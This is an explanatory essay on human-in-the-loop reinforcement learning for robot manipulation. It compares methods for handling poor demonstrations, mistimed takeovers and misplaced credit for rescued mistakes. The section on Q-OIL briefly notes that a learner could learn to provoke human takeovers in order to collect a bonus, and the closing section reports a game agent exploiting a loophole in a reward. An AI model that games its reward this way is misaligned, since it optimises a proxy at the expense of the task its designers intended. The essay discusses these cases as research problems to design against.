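### The expert's detour

In a hypothetical maze, the goal is 12 steps from a fork on one side and 20 on the other, and the expert always takes the longer side. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 at the fork and the shorter one 0.99¹² = 0.886, a difference of 0.068.

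If the learner receives a penalty of 0.1 for departing from the expert at the fork, the short route is worth only 0.786, so the learner takes the detour no matter how long it trains. Any fixed penalty above 0.068 has this effect. A penalty that starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 2% after every episode falls below that threshold after 19 episodes, and from then on the short route is better.

The learner may stay on the detour even then. If a failed attempt gets no reward, the short route gives more reward on average only to an agent that completes it more than about 92% of the time (0.818/0.886). An agent that has practised only the expert's route will probably complete the short route less often than that at first.

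When actions are continuous, as they usually are on robots, even a small penalty for deviating from the human's action can do harm. Suppose an action's value falls with the square of its distance from the best action, and the penalty grows with the square of its distance from the human's action. If both terms have equal weight, the policy settles halfway between the two actions.

In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty on a robot arm that had to route two branches of a cable into their slots. Both learners had to stay near human actions, but one was also trained with a squared-distance penalty, weighted equally with the task objective. After about 70 minutes of training, the learner with the penalty succeeded in 45% of episodes and the one without it in 90%. The policy that supplied the actions to imitate reached 65%. Each figure comes from a single training run,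 but the gap is large.

The simplest mistake an agent can inherit from an expert is an inefficient route. The agent can also copy the right action for the wrong reason, learn from corrections that come too late, or get credit for a mistake that a person fixed.

### Copying the wrong cue

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a cloned driving policy that sees both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an excellent predictor of braking, so the clone learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the clone brakes, and the clone doesn't brake until the light comes on. They call this mistake *causal confusion*. The expert did nothing wrong, but the recordings don't show which part of the scene the expert was responding to.

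Extra information can therefore make a clone worse. In an earlier driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, a clone that also received the car's past positions predicted recorded actions better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). A low error on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the misleading cue also predicts the actions in those recordings.

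Their remedy is to train one network on observations with random subsets of the features blanked out, so that it contains a separate policy for every subset. They then find the right subset either by asking the expert what to do in states where these policies choose different actions, or by running the policies and comparing their returns. The first method needed orders of magnitude fewer expert queries than DAgger.

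Large pretrained models have the same weakness. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model to pick up and place objects. In 50 tests where the gripper had closed on nothing, the model failed 82% of the time, typically by lifting anyway.

In successful demonstrations, the robot always lifts after closing its gripper. A policy that checks whether it is holding something fits these recordings no better than one that always lifts, and more recordings of the same kind can't distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues added segments of random motion and failed attempts, each labeled with what the robot actually did, which reduced the failure rate to 44%. They also edited distracting objects into the camera images and wrote more detailed instructions. With all three changes, the failure rate fell to 24%, and success on the ordinary task rose from 42% to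 84%. Random noise and missing inputs left the failure rate at 82%.

Engineers can also look for the recordings from which a clone learns the wrong cue. In a bookshelf task in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), demonstrators mostly pulled books out horizontally when the background was white. The clone often did the same even when another book was stacked on top, causing that book to fall. It succeeded 44% of the time. Finding the responsible recordings and rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84%. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses recordings of the demonstrator's gaze to steer the clone towards the relevant parts of the image.

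### What people do when they take over

Corrections during training should help with wrong cues, because they come from states where the agent is going wrong, but their quality depends on the person giving them. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely to supervise a simulated arm. Each person supervised three tasks, which produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 transitions, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. They also trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its critic to judge every action.

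Simulated supervisors often step in when the agent's current action is much worse than the best one, as in the RLIF experiments. The real participants instead tended to take over when the robot had made little or negative progress over the preceding steps. The robot's individual actions were about as good at those moments as at other times.

A rule based on progress over nine steps identified 61% of the takeover steps in held-out data, compared with 45% for a rule based on single actions. The nine-step rule is still rough, since about five in six of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. However, when Teegavarapu and colleagues used it to simulate supervisors, six learning methods ranked in the same order as in a separate test with four people on two tasks. The rule based on single actions gave a different order.

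They measured the quality of the corrections by comparing how many steps remain to the goal after an action a and after the best action a\*:

suboptimality = n(s,a) / n(s,a\*)

With a reward only at the goal, an action's value is proportional to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps left to the goal, so the reference critic's values give an estimate of n. A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. The participants' demonstrations averaged 1.91 and their corrections 3.16. About 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have made, and 30% moved the robot further from success. The participant's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

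These scores rely on a learned critic, and the participants controlled the arm through a simplified interface. But the difference makes sense, because a demonstrator starts from a convenient position with a plan, whereas a supervisor has to take over when the robot is already failing. The supervisor may also approach the task differently, such as by grasping an object from the left when the robot has learned to grasp it from the right.

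### A bonus that stays where the human acted

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on these findings, treats a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. Every step under human control earns a small bonus b, which was 0.025 in most experiments. The learner trains two critics towards these targets:

- task critic: r + γQ_task(s′,a′)
- optimistic critic: r + bonus + γQ_task(s′,a′)

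As before, a′ is the current policy's action in s′. The bonus is b if a person acted and zero otherwise. The actor follows the optimistic critic and also has a weak imitation term.

With a single critic, the bonus would also raise the estimated value of the mistake that caused the takeover. Suppose the robot misses a peg and a person then steers for ten steps, each earning a bonus of 0.025. At γ = 0.99, the discounted bonuses would make missing the peg appear to be worth about 0.24 more than it is. The agent could learn to cause takeovers, like the driving agent that headed for the edge of the road. In Q-OIL, both critics use the task critic to estimate future value, and the task critic is trained without the bonus, so each human action gains 0.025 without raising the value of the mistake.

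Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrated this in a 20 × 20 grid with a noisy expert. With one critic, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose towards the goal and the agent learned to reach it. In simulated robot tasks, the two-critic version worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

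Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL reached the highest success rates and needed fewer takeovers, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. On a real arm with one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30% less human effort.

The researchers also used it to improve a pretrained model that controls two arms. They compared it with BC+RL, the same learner without the bonus.

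| Task | BC+RL | Q-OIL | Steps under human control, BC+RL | Steps under human control, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The success rates come from 30 test episodes for the first task and only 10 for the second. In simulation, the advantage was largest when corrections came from weak policies. With perfect corrections, most methods did well, including pure imitation.

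Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades on its own because takeovers become rarer. Bonuses do make up a smaller share of the training data over time, but a particular human action may keep its bonus. At the fork in the maze, the detour would be worth 0.818 + 0.025 = 0.843, still less than 0.886, so a bonus of this size is harmless. A bonus of 0.1 would make the detour look better. The imitation term does not fade either, because its weight is fixed.

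### Credit for a rescued blunder

Using two critics prevents the blunder from being credited with the bonus, but it can still be credited with the task reward. If a person rescues the episode, the recording contains a bad action followed by success. With γ = 0.98 and a reward of 1 for success, a blunder 20 steps before a rescued success has a recorded return of 0.67, although the agent would have earned nothing without the rescue.

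Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, correct this with a method called PACT. They first train a small network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far the task has progressed. When an episode includes a takeover, the software looks for a drop in estimated progress beforehand and marks the steps from there until progress resumes or the person steps in. It then lowers the critic's target for those steps:

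r + γQ(s′,a′) − ω · max[Q(s_h,a_agent) − Q(s_h,a_human), 0]

Here s_h is the state in which the person took over. The last factor measures how far the critic wrongly rates the agent's action above the correction. The weight ω rises from 0.05 at the first marked step to 1 at the last, because later steps are more likely to have caused the takeover. PACT also moves the actor directly towards the correction and away from the rejected action.

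Across five tasks on a real robot arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. In an insertion task, removing the correction to the critic lowered the success rate after 30 minutes from 90% to 60%.

Liu and colleagues also compared the critics' estimates on marked steps with the recorded returns. HIL-SERL's estimates were 0.02 to 0.11 above the returns, and PACT's were 0.04 to 0.15 below them. The returns include the human rescue, so they overstate what the agent could achieve alone, and an estimate below them may be more accurate.

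PACT applies no correction when the critic already scores the human's action higher, even if the critic overvalues the whole episode. Its progress estimate also assumes that the demonstrations are nearly optimal and advance steadily, so it would count the expert's detour as normal progress.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, instead train the critic on recorded returns, so that useful corrections get credit quickly. In each state, the actor copies whichever action the critic rates higher, its own or the recorded one. On a real USB insertion task, this learner reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours. But recorded returns also give full credit to a mistake that is later corrected, and the actor may then copy the mistake. Wang and Wang acknowledge that the critic's early errors can lead the actor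 to copy the wrong action, and they have not yet tested the two parts of their method separately.

### Takeovers at inconsistent times

RLIF and similar methods penalise the step just before a takeover, so a late reaction puts the penalty on the wrong action. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the marked times differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

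An ordinary critic averages over these differences. GAINS trains critics that predict a range of possible returns for each action, and discards the highest predictions when it computes training targets. To choose an action, it samples several candidates from the policy and averages roughly the lowest 70% of each candidate's predicted returns.

Suppose one action always returns 5, while another returns 2 or 10 with equal probability. The second averages 6, but its lowest 70% of outcomes average 4.3, so GAINS takes the first. GAINS therefore avoids actions that sometimes provoke a takeover, even if the person's timing is unpredictable.

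In a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, 44 points more than RLIF and 67 more than HIL-SERL. Removing the cautious rule for choosing actions lowered success by 13 points and added an average of 28 safety violations over training. On two real-world tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS reached over 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes and finished faster than the human demonstrators.

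In the simulated experiments, people decided when to intervene, but trained expert policies supplied the corrective actions. The results therefore cover badly timed interventions but not bad corrections. Zhang and colleagues also didn't vary how consistent the operators were, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from handling late takeovers and how much from a more cautious learner.

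### Clumsy takeovers on humanoid robots

Bad steering is a bigger problem on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator wearing motion-capture equipment and a virtual-reality headset takes control of the robot's whole body. The operator must first match the robot's posture. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or continue the failing movement for a while.

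The researchers therefore divide each rescued episode into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. Each ordinary step earns −1, and the end of the adaptation earns a penalty of −500. If the adaptation ends at step 200 and the operator finishes the task at step 300, the return is about −800 from the start of the episode but about −100 from the start of the recovery. The robot's mistake and the operator's clumsy adaptation get no credit for the rescue, while the recovery keeps its high value.

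ROVE's critic also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. Suppose a state leads equally often to returns of −100 and −600. An ordinary critic would learn the average, −350. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the critic learns −150 instead, which is closer to what a competent recovery achieves. The software then marks the 30% of recorded action sequences with the highest advantages as good, and the policy learns to produce similar ones.

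In both tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, HG-DAgger, which copies every correction, performed worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations. After three rounds of practice and correction, ROVE's success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% in the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% in the toaster task.

The placement of the penalty seems to matter. Moving it from the end of the adaptation to the start of the takeover lowered whiteboard success from 65% to 50%, though with 20 test trials this is a difference of only three successes. Both versions used a longer prediction horizon than the main experiment.

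### Anchoring values to successful human actions

ReF-HIL uses human experience to set a minimum for the critic's estimates. A separate learner trains on successful demonstrations and on takeovers that a person continued until the task was complete. This learner proposes a reference action for each state and estimates the action's value. If the main critic rates the reference action below this estimate, training raises the rating, but it leaves higher ratings alone. The agent can therefore learn that an action is worth more than human experience suggests.

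The robot's mistake before a person takes over does not count as successful human experience. Training also lowers the values of up to ten of the robot's actions before each takeover, relative to the reference action. A person can mark states from which success is no longer possible, and the critics then learn that only losses follow from those states.

Finally, a *Human Action Fence* defines a region around the actions people have taken in similar states. The actor follows the critic within this region, with no penalty for differing from the human. The critic gives every action outside the region a lower value than the reference action, and that value falls with distance.

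The table gives success rates on a real arm without human help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 87% | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 77% | 2% | 37% | 100% |
| Assembling gears | 38% | 7% | 10% | 95% |
| Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Routing two cable branches | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes, depending on the task. HIL-SERL's low scores may be partly due to limited training time, since it eventually mastered Wang and Wang's insertion task. Success at cable routing fell from 95% to 47% without the value anchoring.

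Removing the fence lowered success on four tasks, but on gear assembly it raised success from 95% to 100% and roughly halved the time needed. A fence can also preserve the expert's detour. If nobody has taken the short route, its first step may lie outside the fence, and the critic then has to rate that step below the detour, whatever results the agent gets from it.

### How the protections compare

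All these methods try to benefit from human guidance without becoming dependent on it. The maze shows how their safeguards differ.

| Protection | What happens to the detour | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations as a potential | The short route stays better by 0.068 | The task reward is right, and the agent still tries the short route |
| Filter | Copying stops once the critic rates the short route higher | The critic compares the two routes correctly |
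| Fading weight | Copying stops once the penalty is below 0.068 | The weight fades at the right pace |
| Human data in the replay buffer, with no imitation term | The agent can switch as soon as it learns the short route | The task reward is right, and the agent gets enough experience |
| Action fence | The detour stays if the short route is outside the fence | Good actions lie close to human ones |

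Only potential-based shaping has a mathematical guarantee, and that guarantee doesn't cover the speed of learning. Poor guidance can slow learning a lot even when it doesn't change the final result. Gomaa and Mahdy (2023), in *Unveiling the Role of Expert Guidance*, trained agents to shoot birds in a simple game, using either a good demonstration or a recording in which the same player missed some birds on purpose. The agent given the poor recording still learned the game but took twice as long.

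A filter uses the critic's estimates to evaluate each correction, so it can keep a good one and drop a bad one in the same state. But the critic learns from the same human data. If it assigns a high value to a mistake because a later action made up for it, the filter may keep the mistake. A fading weight doesn't need an accurate critic, but it reduces the influence of good and bad advice alike. If it fades before the agent has learned the task, the guidance is wasted. Hug-DRL's adaptive weight combines a filter with a schedule, so it needs both an accurate critic and a well-timed fade.

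Putting human data in the replay buffer constrains the agent least, but it also helps least at the start of training, which may be why HIL-SERL did poorly in several of the shorter comparisons. PACT, ROVE and ReF-HIL speed up learning by lowering the value of what the agent did before a person took over, which assumes that the person was right to step in. A supervisor who stops the agent whenever it tries the short route would teach it that the short route is bad.

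### Without a reliable task reward

Most of these protections need a trustworthy task reward. In the maze, the discounted reward gives a 12-step route a higher return than a 20-step one. Without that reward, the critic cannot rank the short route above the long one, a filter has nothing to compare, and an agent has no objective left once its imitation penalty has faded.

Better imitation doesn't fill this gap. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that one family of robust imitation methods changes the states in which the learner practises copying the expert, but not the behaviour it copies. A learner trained this way may follow the detour more reliably. Asking the expert more questions, as de Haan and colleagues' method does, can reveal which cue the expert responds to, but an expert who thinks the detour is the best route will still recommend it.

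People can still judge behaviour that they lack the skill to demonstrate. A supervisor who would never have found the short route may recognise it as better after watching the agent take it. Comparisons between clips of the agent's attempts can capture this judgement if the clips are long enough to show which route is shorter. Clips of one or two seconds, like those in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, would be too short. RLIF also relies on the supervisor's judgement, but the agent can keep taking any detour that the supervisor tolerates.

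A hand-written reward may replace the expert's mistakes with the designer's. In a harder version of the bird game, Gomaa and Mahdy combined the game's reward with a method that rewards the agent for resembling the demonstrator. The agent scored 1.67, against 1.5 for the human recordings. It did so by learning where birds usually appear and shooting there, a loophole the human player had not used.
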